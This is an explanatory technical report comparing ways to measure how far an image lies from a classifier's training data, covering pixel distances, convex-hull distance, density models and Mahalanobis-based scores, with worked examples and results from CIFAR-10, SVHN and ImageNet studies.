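# Choosing a distance metric to describe out-of-distribution images

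## What it means to measure how far an image is from the training data

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as dog, truck or ship. It learns to do this from a large collection of labelled pictures, called the training data, and researchers usually first test it on other pictures from the same source. In use, it also receives other kinds of pictures, such as photographs from a different camera, drawings, and pictures of objects that aren't on the list. The training data are a sample from a distribution, which is the whole population of possible pictures, common and rare. A picture from the same distribution is in-distribution, and one from a different distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD).

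Researchers often want to know how much a picture differs from the training data, not only whether it is out-of-distribution. They express this as a distance, a number that is zero for two identical pictures and generally grows as they become less alike. A distance can help to reject pictures that a classifier shouldn't label, or to measure how severe a test is. Some researchers also use distances to predict a classifier's errors or explain its answers. There are many ways to compute a distance, and two reasonable ways can rank the same pictures in opposite order.

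### From pixels to features

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. In *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture for Stanford students, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) write these numbers in one long row, called a vector. An image of 32 by 32 pixels becomes a vector of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The image is then a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which researchers call pixel space. One can measure the distance between two points in this space much as one would on a map.

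A neural network passes this vector through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous list. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) introduced AlexNet, a network that takes 150,528 numbers as input. Its last hidden layer (hidden layers are those between input and output) has 4,096 numbers, and its output layer has 1,000, one score for each class. The image gets the label of the class with the highest score. The 4,096 numbers are the image's features, and the space they form is feature space. The class scores are only weighted sums of the features, so the earlier layers have to arrange the images so that weighted sums can tell the classes apart. Two pictures of the same kind of object therefore tend to lie close together in feature space, even when their pixels differ. The paper also reports which training images had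 features closest to those of a test image. These images were generally not close to the test image in pixel space, and the dogs among them stood in a variety of poses.

### Kinds of shift

Suppose someone trains a classifier on daylight photographs of dogs, trucks and ships. A new daylight photograph of a dog is in-distribution. A blurred one shows a covariate shift, a change in how images look that leaves the correct label among the known classes. A photograph of an airplane shows a semantic shift, because its class is absent from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model cannot classify such an image correctly, because the right label is not among those it can choose. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data, as a photograph of a cat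 would here, and far-OOD if they hardly resemble it at all, as with a close-up of a house number.

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in conflicting ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for methods that detect OOD images, counts only new classes as OOD. A blurry dog is still in-distribution, because a classifier ought to recognise it as a dog. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same convention. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts any difference between the training and test distributions, including covariate shift. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) goes further and treats several related research topics, each with its own name for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, as one problem at different levels of difficulty. This report uses the survey's broader definition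 because it includes the sort of images on which distance metrics disagree, such as blurred and sketched dogs.

The line between near and far is even less settled. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near-OOD data by a semantic shift alone and far-OOD data by a semantic shift plus an obvious covariate shift. In the later version, Zhang and colleagues sort by content where they can. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, other specific objects such as bottles and apples are near-OOD, while digits, textures and scenery are far-OOD. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand diverse classes, they found it hard to sort by meaning, so they looked at how well existing detectors did on each dataset and put the difficult ones in the near group. This is practical, but the ImageNet results can't be used as evidence that near-OOD images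 are harder to detect, because the near group was chosen for being hard to detect.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) measures distance from the training data using CLIP, a separate network trained on images paired with text, then uses a clustering algorithm to group datasets as near, mid or far. House-number images were mid for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 but far for those trained on TinyImageNet, a cut-down ImageNet. Whether an image is near or far therefore depends on both the training set and how distance is measured.

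### Three choices behind one number

Suppose a training photograph shows a dog sitting on a lawn, and we compare it with four other pictures: the same photograph shifted a few pixels to the left, the same photograph at half brightness, a pencil sketch of a dog, and a photograph of a cat in the same pose on the same lawn. Someone who cares about what the picture shows will say the cat is farthest from the original, while someone who cares about how it looks will probably say the sketch is. A computed distance can give either answer, or neither, depending on three choices that the phrase "distance to the training data" doesn't specify.

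The first is the representation, meaning the numbers that stand for the image. In pixel space, the cat image may well be closest, since most of the picture is unchanged lawn. The shifted photograph can be surprisingly far away. *Not just a matter of semantics* (2018) notes that shifting an image by a single pixel significantly changes its distance even to the unshifted original. Li, Adeli and colleagues show three altered versions of a portrait, one partly covered, one shifted by a pixel and one tinted, all at the same pixel distance from the original. *Variational Diffusion Auto-encoder* (2023) reproduces cases from ImageNet in which a slightly altered photograph is farther from the original than a quite different photograph is. These hand-picked examples prove that such reversals occur, but not how common they are.

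Even in pixel space, the distance between images depends on how colours are written as numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, takes 2,000 random pairs of colours, each pair exactly 30 units apart in the usual red-green-blue values, and converts them to CIELAB, a colour space designed to make distances match perceived differences. In CIELAB, the distances within these pairs range from 3.0 to 38.1 units.

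In the classifier's own feature space, an image's distance from the training data depends on what the classifier was trained to distinguish. A classifier trained only on dogs, trucks and ships never had to separate cats from dogs, so it may place a cat among the dogs. Retraining it with a cat class should move the cat away, but cats would then no longer be a new class. The remaining option is a reference encoder, a separately trained network such as CLIP whose features are used to measure distances for another model. Which images it places close together depends on its own training and not on the classifier's list of labels.

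The second choice is the formula for the distance between two points. For two vectors x and y of n numbers each, four formulas are common:

- L1 distance adds up the absolute differences: |x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|.
- L2 or Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the points: √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²).
- Maximum distance keeps only the largest of the differences |xᵢ − yᵢ|.
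- Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors: 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where x · y is the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ and ‖x‖ is the length of x. It ignores the lengths of the vectors and compares only their directions.

Distance metrics can rank altered copies of an image differently, even when the image has only four grey pixels. Suppose the pixels are 40, 200, 20 and 100. One altered copy has half the brightness (20, 100, 10, 50), and another changes only the second pixel, from 200 to 90.

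| Distance from the original | Half brightness | One pixel changed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 180 | 110 |
| L2 | 114 | 110 |
| Maximum | 100 | 110 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.07 |

The dimmed copy is farther away by L1 and L2, but the copy with the changed pixel is farther away by maximum and cosine distance. The dog photograph at half brightness would also have a cosine distance of zero from the original (apart from rounding), however large its L1 distance. According to *A Perceptually Based Comparison of Image Similarity Metrics*, there is often no principled reason for choosing between L1 and L2.

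In feature space, L2 distance and cosine distance always put images in the same order if every feature vector is scaled to length one, because the square of the L2 distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applies this scaling before computing L2 distances.

The third choice is the rule that turns many distances into one, because a test image has a separate distance to each of, say, 50,000 training images. The simplest rule keeps the smallest, called the nearest-neighbour distance, but a single odd training image can then decide the result. Sun and colleagues instead use the distance to the k-th nearest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. Other researchers average the features of each class and take the distance to the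 closest class mean, either unscaled or as a Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the training data vary along it. Another option is the distance to the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training images. A distribution distance compares two whole sets of images, so it can't be used to score a single image.

These rules can disagree even when the representation and the formula are fixed. For example, if each image is a single number, a training class might contain the values 0, 1, 9 and 10. A test image with the value 5 is at the class mean and inside the convex hull, so its distance is zero under both of those rules, but its nearest neighbour is 4 away. A test image with the value 12 is 7 from the mean, 2 from the hull and 2 from its nearest neighbour. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore places 5 farther from the training data than 12, while the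 other two rules place 12 farther. This problem arises whenever a class forms separate clusters, which is one reason Sun and colleagues avoid rules that assume a particular shape for each class.

### How researchers score a distance

To test whether a distance separates OOD images from in-distribution ones, researchers compute it for a batch of each. They most often summarize the results with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD image has a larger distance than a randomly chosen in-distribution image. For example, if three in-distribution images have distances 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD images have distances 3 and 5, the OOD image has the larger distance in five of the six possible pairs (3 is less than 4), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, which *A Baseline for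 Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) writes as 50% and 100%.

A working system needs a threshold beyond which it rejects an image. The false-positive rate at 95% is the share of OOD images that a system accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses this definition, in which "positive" means in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues call the OOD images positive, which, taken literally, makes the measure the share of in-distribution images rejected when the threshold rejects 95% of OOD images.

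Two methods can accept almost the same share of OOD images at the 95% threshold and still differ in AUROC. In tests with CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance accepted 37.9% of OOD images on average at that threshold, and ODIN, a method that works from the class scores, accepted 38.4%. Their average AUROCs were 0.865 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.930 for ODIN.

Spearman correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 when two lists put the same items in the same order, −1 when one list reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Suppose a person ranks the four dog alternatives, from closest to farthest, as shifted, darkened, sketch, cat, while a pixel distance gives cat, shifted, darkened, sketch. The first three items each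 differ by one rank and the cat by three, so S = 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12 and the correlation is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used Spearman correlation to check their near, mid and far groups. Three versions of CLIP gave similar orderings of the datasets on three of the researchers' four distances, with correlations of at least 0.83. The fourth distance, which compares images with the names of the classes, was unstable.

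### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of image collections.

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training, according to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*.
- SVHN holds over 600,000 digits from house numbers in Google Street View, as its page at Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, describes it.
- ImageNet comprises over 15 million photographs in roughly 22,000 categories, but most work, like *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, uses a subset with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images.
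- ImageNet-C is a corrupted version that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and changed brightness, at five severities each.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), has 50,000 images, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
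- NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", contains 5,879 images in 64 new classes, which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected one by one.

The inspection was necessary because earlier OOD test sets for ImageNet were badly contaminated. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of those from Places and 57.0% of those from Species. For example, a picture of a hayfield counted as OOD although hay is an ImageNet class. A distance that correctly places such a picture close to the training data is scored as wrong. The same check found ImageNet objects in 41.6% of the images from SSB-hard, which Zhang and colleagues use alongside NINCO as near-OOD data for ImageNet, so that group may be difficult partly because some of its images are mislabeled as OOD.

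Some researchers measure distance in raw pixels, some in the classifier's own features, and some in the features of a separately trained encoder. Others object to treating any such distance as a test of whether an image is out of distribution. They disagree about whether a distance matches human judgements of similarity, whether it predicts where a model will make errors, and whether closeness to particular training images explains the model's predictions.

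## The case for measuring distance in raw pixels

The argument for measuring distance in pixel space starts with the fact that a classifier receives an image only as pixels. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) describes a classifier as a function that divides pixel space into regions and assigns a class to each. Training determines where the borders between these regions, called decision boundaries, lie near the training images. The label of a new image depends on how the boundaries extend farther out, so the image's distance from the training images matters.

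In *Deep Learning Generalization, Extrapolation, and Over-parameterization*, Yousefzadeh (2022) argues, contrary to some critics, that positions in pixel space matter because a classifier is a function and pixel space is the set of inputs it accepts. He notes that classifiers do better on new images when researchers push the decision boundaries away from the training images in pixel space. Adversarial examples are also only a small distance in pixel space from the original images, since they are altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's label.

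Pixel distance also needs no trained network, so it is the same for every classifier, even after retraining. It can't inherit a network's errors, such as placing cats among dogs because the training data had no cats. The L2 distance between two images in pixel space is zero only if they are identical.

### Distance to the convex hull

Yousefzadeh measures how far a test image lies from the convex hull of the training images. If the training images are the vectors t₁, …, tₙ, the hull contains every blend α₁t₁ + … + αₙtₙ whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. The projection of a test image x is the blend closest to it. To find it, one chooses the weights that

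minimise ‖x − (α₁t₁ + … + αₙtₙ)‖², subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + αₙ = 1.

For example, take three training images of two pixels each, (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100), and a test image (100, 100). The closest blend is (50, 50), half of the second image and half of the third, at a distance of 70.7. The nearest single training image is 100 away.

For CIFAR-10, each projection requires 50,000 weights, one per training image. Yousefzadeh first solves the problem for part of the training set, then adds the rest piece by piece, starting each time from the previous solution. This saves time without changing the answer, because the problem has no false minima where the search could get stuck. Nearly all the weights are zero. The projection of one test image, for instance, blends only 26 training images.

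Every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of the training images. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) reports that the distances to the hull range from 1% to 27% of its diameter and average 10%. The diameter, the largest distance between any two training images, is 13,621, so an average test image is about 1,360 from the hull. By comparison, two training images are 4,838 apart on average, and the closest pair are 701 apart. Yousefzadeh concludes that the distances to the hull are moderate but too large to dismiss as noise.

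Comparing distances to the hull with the training set's diameter makes them look smaller than they are. Two images of this size can be at most 255 × √3,072 ≈ 14,134 apart, the distance from solid black to solid white. The diameter, 13,621, is close to that limit because the training set happens to contain one nearly black image and one nearly white one. An average test image's distance to the hull is 10% of the diameter but 28% of the average distance between training images.

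Yousefzadeh and Mollick also report that a trained network's accuracy falls from above 90% on the test images to 33% on their projections. Most projections look vague to people as well, which suggests that the part of an image outside the hull holds much of what makes it recognisable. But the result also counts against hull distance as a measure of unfamiliarity. Each projection is a blend of several photographs that no camera would produce, yet its hull distance is zero. The network does far better on the original photographs, even though their distances reach about 3,500.

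The same authors tried hull distance on OOD images, with MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, as the training set. Distance to the hull of the training images separates most MNIST test images from most CIFAR-10 images, and they suggest it as a straightforward way to detect OOD inputs. This is an easy test because the digits are light strokes on a black background, and few colour photographs resemble any blend of them. Detecting plainer pictures is harder when the training set consists of varied photographs.

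### Why new images fall outside the hull

All the CIFAR-10 test images are outside the hull, but that does not mean they are all OOD. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 to show that new points usually fall outside the hull in a space with many dimensions. Suppose someone draws N training points and one new point uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that the new point falls inside the hull of the others tends to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. As a rough guide, 50,000 points are enough for about 42 dimensions, and one would need about 10^459 points for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

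Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, since photographs aren't random points in a ball. They cropped or shrank images from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet to at most 147 pixel values each. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they kept more values. In another test, they replaced each CIFAR image with a few random weighted sums of its pixels. The hull contained 89% of the test images with 10 sums, 41% with 20, and 15% with 30. The share fell similarly when they used features from a trained network.

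*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, a 2022 reply, objects that images often occupy an "intrinsic manifold", a space with far fewer dimensions than their pixel count. Balestriero and colleagues had already tested this idea the year before with points along a bent line, which has only one dimension. They still needed exponentially more points as the line bent through more dimensions. The number needed depends on the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that contains all the data.

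Suppose the training data are 12 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Their convex hull is a 12-sided polygon, so all other points on the circle lie outside it, but by no more than 0.034. A point twice as far from the centre is at least 1 away from the polygon. The distance to the hull therefore distinguishes new points on the circle from points far off it, even though both lie outside the hull.

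Yousefzadeh also relies on how far an image lies outside the hull. He reports that shuffling the pixel values of all the CIFAR-10 images puts the test images orders of magnitude farther from the hull of the shuffled training images, and that images made of random pixels are farther still. Some increase is plausible, but not one that large. A hull always contains the average of its images, which for random pixels is a uniform mid-grey. An image of random pixels is only about 4,080 from mid-grey, so its distance to the hull is at most about three times the 1,360 of an average real test image. The farthest real test image, at about 3,500, is close to that limit.

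### Which images are far apart in pixels

Yousefzadeh and Mollick show that the CIFAR-10 test images farthest from the hull in pixel space are mostly very white or very black, while those farthest from it in the classifier's feature space are not. Pixel values range from 0 to 255, so an image with nearly all its pixels at one end of that range sits in a corner of pixel space, far from most blends of training images. A photo of an ordinary truck on a white background can therefore be farther from the hull than a photo of a strange object in dull light.

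Fine patterns, such as those in fur, grass and brickwork, cause a different problem. If a row of eight pixels alternates between 0 and 1, shifting it by one pixel keeps the same stripes but changes every pixel by 1, so the L2 distance is √8 ≈ 2.83. A uniform grey row with every pixel at 0.5 differs from the original by only 0.5 per pixel, so it is half as far away (√2 ≈ 1.41) despite having no stripes. Grey is also closer by L1 (4 against 8), maximum distance (0.5 against 1) and cosine distance (0.29 against 1). Hull distance makes this worse, because grey is the average of the two striped rows and so lies in their hull.

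The bias towards grey is general. For any image x, the average squared L2 distance to the training images equals ‖x − m‖² + V, where m is the average training image and V is the average squared distance of the training images from m. V is the same for every x, so the image with the lowest average squared distance is m, a greyish blur. In CIFAR-10, a typical training image is only about 4,838/√2 ≈ 3,400 from m, while two training images are 4,838 apart on average.

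Pixel distances can also mislead when comparing whole sets of images. In *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied ways to score image generators. In one experiment they made a set of images steadily less varied by collapsing clusters of similar images towards their centres, which should have increased the set's distance from the real images. Two of the measures fell instead when computed on pixels, but all of them responded correctly when computed on the features of a trained network.

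Distances are also harder to tell apart in spaces with many dimensions. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) prove that under broad conditions the distance to the nearest data point approaches the distance to the farthest one as the number of dimensions grows. They observed this with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. This happens because a squared L2 distance is a sum with one term per dimension. If the terms are independent, high and low ones largely cancel out, so the total varies little relative to its size. For 32 by 32 colour images with random pixels, the distance between two images averages about 5,770, with a standard deviation of about 1.1% of that. Among the 1.25 billion pairs in a set of 50,000 such images, even the closest would be only about 6% below the average.

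Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, argue for using L1 rather than L2 in high dimensions, and also examine formulas that raise the differences to a power below one. For the random images above, though, switching to L1 only increases the standard deviation from 1.1% to 1.3% of the average.

Real photographs are much less affected, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the terms of the sum are far from independent. The distance between the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images is 86% below the average, compared with 6% for images of random pixels. That pair could be near-duplicates, so the figure doesn't show how distinct a typical test image's nearest neighbour is. It does show that a theorem about high dimensions can't settle whether pixel distances are meaningful for photographs, and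 Beyer and colleagues caution against reading too much into their result.

### Density models trained on pixels

One can train a model to estimate how probable each arrangement of pixels is and treat improbable images as far from the training data, instead of comparing a test image with stored training images. These are called density models because they estimate a density, or how tightly probability is packed around a point. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this approach in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a network that converts images into simple random noise by reversible steps and can therefore compute an exact density. They report the result in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image.

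After training on CIFAR-10, Glow assigned 3.464 bits per dimension to CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 to SVHN house numbers. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the model rated a typical house number as roughly 2^3,300 times more probable than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. It assigned even higher probability to images of a single colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Two other kinds of density model also assigned higher probability to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. A Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10.

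Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the pixel values. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. If a density peaks near the average image and falls away from it, images closer to the average receive higher density. In support of this, moving the pixel values of either dataset towards mid-grey raised its density.

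Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, offer complexity as the explanation instead. They estimated an image's complexity from the number of bits a standard image compressor needs to store it. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between complexity and log density was below −0.9. They also averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until only one colour was left, and the density rose at each step.

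Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size L(x) from the model's estimate, with both in bits per dimension: S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x). A high score means that the model needs more bits to encode the image than a general-purpose compressor does. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++ is a density model that predicts an image one pixel at a time.

| OOD images | Glow, density only | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density only | PixelCNN++, corrected |
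|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction works very well for plain images. It helps much less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose photographs are about as complex as those of CIFAR-10 and differ mainly in what they show. With PixelCNN++, the corrected score performs close to chance on CIFAR-100 and worse than density alone on TinyImageNet.

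A model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it assigns them a higher probability density than its training data. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this by distinguishing density from probability, which is density multiplied by volume. A density of 1,000 over an interval of length 0.000001 gives a probability of only one in a thousand. Simple images vary in fewer directions than complex ones, so a model can place a high peak over them that is too thin to contain much probability. Kamkari and colleagues therefore also estimate how many directions the images around a test image can vary in, and accept the test image only if both this number and the density are high. Their method matched or beat the best detectors built on the same models. It doesn't by itself explain why the peak falls on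 house numbers, so they cite earlier findings that such models mainly capture local relations between pixels.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, cast doubt on the explanation by spread. They added faint noise to the SVHN images, and Glow then rated them as less probable than CIFAR-10. The variance of the SVHN pixels had barely moved, from 0.05023 to 0.05027 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and was still well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10. (The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the change in the total fits only if 0.0064 is its standard deviation, which is less than two of the 255 pixel steps.)

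They also found that the bias toward simple images holds within CIFAR-10 itself. PixelCNN++'s ranking of the test images had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with their ranking by compressed size. When Lu and colleagues retrained Glow on a single, very complex photograph, its ranking of the test images still had a correlation of at least 0.84 with its ranking after full training. The same experiment with PixelCNN++ gave a correlation of only 0.13. A correction modelled on that of Serrà and colleagues left the ranking from simple to complex largely unchanged.

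The cause of this failure is still unknown. *Resultant* (2024) lists several competing explanations and calls the question unresolved, as do Lu and colleagues. The failure is easy to reproduce, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) again reports higher densities for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 test images.

### How a defender of pixel distance can reply

A density model is a neural network, so its failures may be due more to the network than to the use of pixels. The experiment with a single training photograph supports this, since Glow can hardly have learned its ranking from one picture. Plain L2 distance is also much less sensitive to faint noise. The noise that reversed Glow's ranking moves an image by only about 90 units, compared with the 1,360 between an average test image and the hull. But this defence is only partial, because the stripes and the average image show that L2 distance favours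 greyish, low-contrast images even without a network.

Another reply is to transform the pixels by a fixed formula before measuring distance, which still requires no trained network. Yousefzadeh cites a 2020 study he did with Huang that used wavelets, a standard way of splitting an image into coarse and fine detail. They described each MNIST image by 100 wavelet numbers and gave it the label of the class whose hull was closest. This method labelled more than 98.5% of the test images correctly. However, MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so they largely avoid the shifts that disturb pixel distances in photographs.

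Yousefzadeh accepts that pixel distances are not always meaningful. He notes that recolouring a cat, moving it within the picture or changing the background can produce a large pixel distance, which makes it hard to say where outside the hull OOD images begin. The case for pixel distance is therefore narrower, and rests on its use for questions about the input itself when the images are aligned. Pixel distance can measure how much noise someone has added to a photograph, find near-duplicates in a dataset, or give the size of the smallest change that alters a classifier's label.

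## The case for measuring distance in the classifier's own features

Two photographs of the same cat can be far apart in pixel space if the cat has moved within the picture. A classifier should give both the same label, so training pushes it to compute similar features for them. By the last hidden layer, the network has discarded much of the variation that doesn't affect the label. This is the main argument for measuring distance in that layer, where a large distance shows that an image's features are unusual for this model.

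*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes the limit of this process, called neural collapse. If training continues long after the network labels every training image correctly, the features of each class converge towards the class mean, and the class means move to equal distances from one another. Real networks collapse only partially, but images of the same class still tend to form tight clusters.

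Distance in feature space also changes when the model changes, which supporters count as an advantage. If a classifier that was not trained on cats places a cat image close to dog images, the small distance is misleading for someone who wants to know whether the animal is new, but it accurately describes how this classifier represents the cat.

The class scores are specific to the model too, but rejecting only images with no high score can miss images far from all the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that a classifier can give such images confident scores. For example, a network might have a single feature f and two classes with scores f and −f, where the training images of the two classes have features near 3 and −3. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities,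 gives an image with f = 3 a probability of 99.8% for the first class. An image with f = 30 gets almost exactly 100%, although it is 27 away from the closer class mean.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee and colleagues introduced the best-known score based on a classifier's features. It takes five steps:

1. Run all the training images through the network and record their features.
2. Average the features of each class to get its mean, μ.
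3. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its own class. From these differences, pooled over all classes, compute a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.
4. For a test image with features f, compute D = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) for every class. This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance to the class mean.
5. Keep the smallest D, and reject the image if it exceeds a threshold.

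For example, suppose two features vary independently within each class, with variances of 4 and 0.25, and one class has its mean at (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 1.5) are 2 and 1.5 from this mean in Euclidean distance, but √(2²/4) = 1 and √(1.5²/0.25) = 3 from it in Mahalanobis distance. The second point is now farther because training images rarely lie that far from the mean in its direction. If a second class has its mean at (6, 0), the points' Mahalanobis distances from that mean are 2 and 4.2, so their smallest distances are still 1 and 3. The formula for D omits the square root, so it gives 1 and 9, which are in the same order.

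All classes share one covariance matrix, partly because each class has too few images to estimate a separate one. With 1,024 features, a covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, while a typical ImageNet class has about 1,200 training images.

The score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional form of the bell curve, and that these distributions differ only in their means. Lee and colleagues justify this with the known result that if the features do follow such distributions, the probability of each class has exactly the form that softmax gives. But features with other distributions can also lead to softmax probabilities, so Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian.

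In one check, labelling test images by the closest class mean in Mahalanobis distance matched the accuracy of the ordinary classifier. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts this as support for the Gaussian assumption. But the support is weak, because the check depends only on which mean is closest, and clusters of many shapes would pass it. Detecting unfamiliar images depends on how the features spread far from the means.

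In the original experiments, the basic Mahalanobis score beat Euclidean distance, but its best results came with two additions. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN house numbers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The basic score accepted 45.5% of the house numbers, while ODIN, which uses the class scores, accepted only 13.5%. Combining the Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network lowered the rate to 8.6%. The second addition slightly alters each test image before measurement to bring its features closer to the nearest class mean. With both additions, the score accepted 3.6%. Earlier layers often separated OOD images better than the last hidden layer did, so some of the variation that the last layer discards is useful for detection.

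### Directions that the classes share

Ren, Fort and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score works well on far-OOD images but often fails on near-OOD ones. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), they trained a network on CIFAR-100, used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, and split each distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. In the 120 directions with the most variance, OOD images were clearly farther from the class means than in-distribution images were. In the remaining directions, the two groups had similar distances, but those directions contributed so much to the total distance that they hid the difference.

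The relative Mahalanobis score is meant to cancel these unhelpful contributions. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training images, ignoring their labels, and computes the squared distance D₀ to it. The score is the smallest D minus D₀.

Suppose one feature separates two classes, with means at 3 and −3 and a variance of 1 within each class. A second feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. Over both classes together, the first feature has a variance of 10. The table compares an in-distribution image at (3, 2.5) with an OOD image at (1, 0).

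| | In-distribution (3, 2.5) | OOD (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest D | 6.25 | 4 |
| D₀ | 7.15 | 0.1 |
| Relative score | −0.9 | 3.9 |

The in-distribution image appears more unusual under the ordinary score because of its second feature. That feature contributes 6.25 to both D and D₀, so it cancels in the relative score, which ranks the two images correctly.

This works only if the directions the classes share contain no sign that an image is OOD. In the example, an image at (3, 100) would also have a relative score of −0.9, even though no training image is near it. The relative score should therefore help with near-OOD images and may hurt with far-OOD ones. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, later tested both scores on 44 networks trained on ImageNet, and the average results fit this pattern. The relative score accepted 58.8% of near-OOD images, and the ordinary score accepted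 62.5%. For far-OOD images, the averages were 30.5% with the relative score and 29.1% with the ordinary one. With ResNet-50, a standard network, the relative score accepted 61.2% of far-OOD images, compared with 32.2% for the ordinary score.

Ren and colleagues found that the relative score raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810 for a network trained only on CIFAR-100. They also tested a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches. It had already been trained on a much larger collection of images. Before training on CIFAR-100, the ordinary score had an AUROC of 0.672 and the relative score 0.799. After training on CIFAR-100, the ordinary score rose to 0.944 and the relative score to 0.931, so the correction no longer helped.

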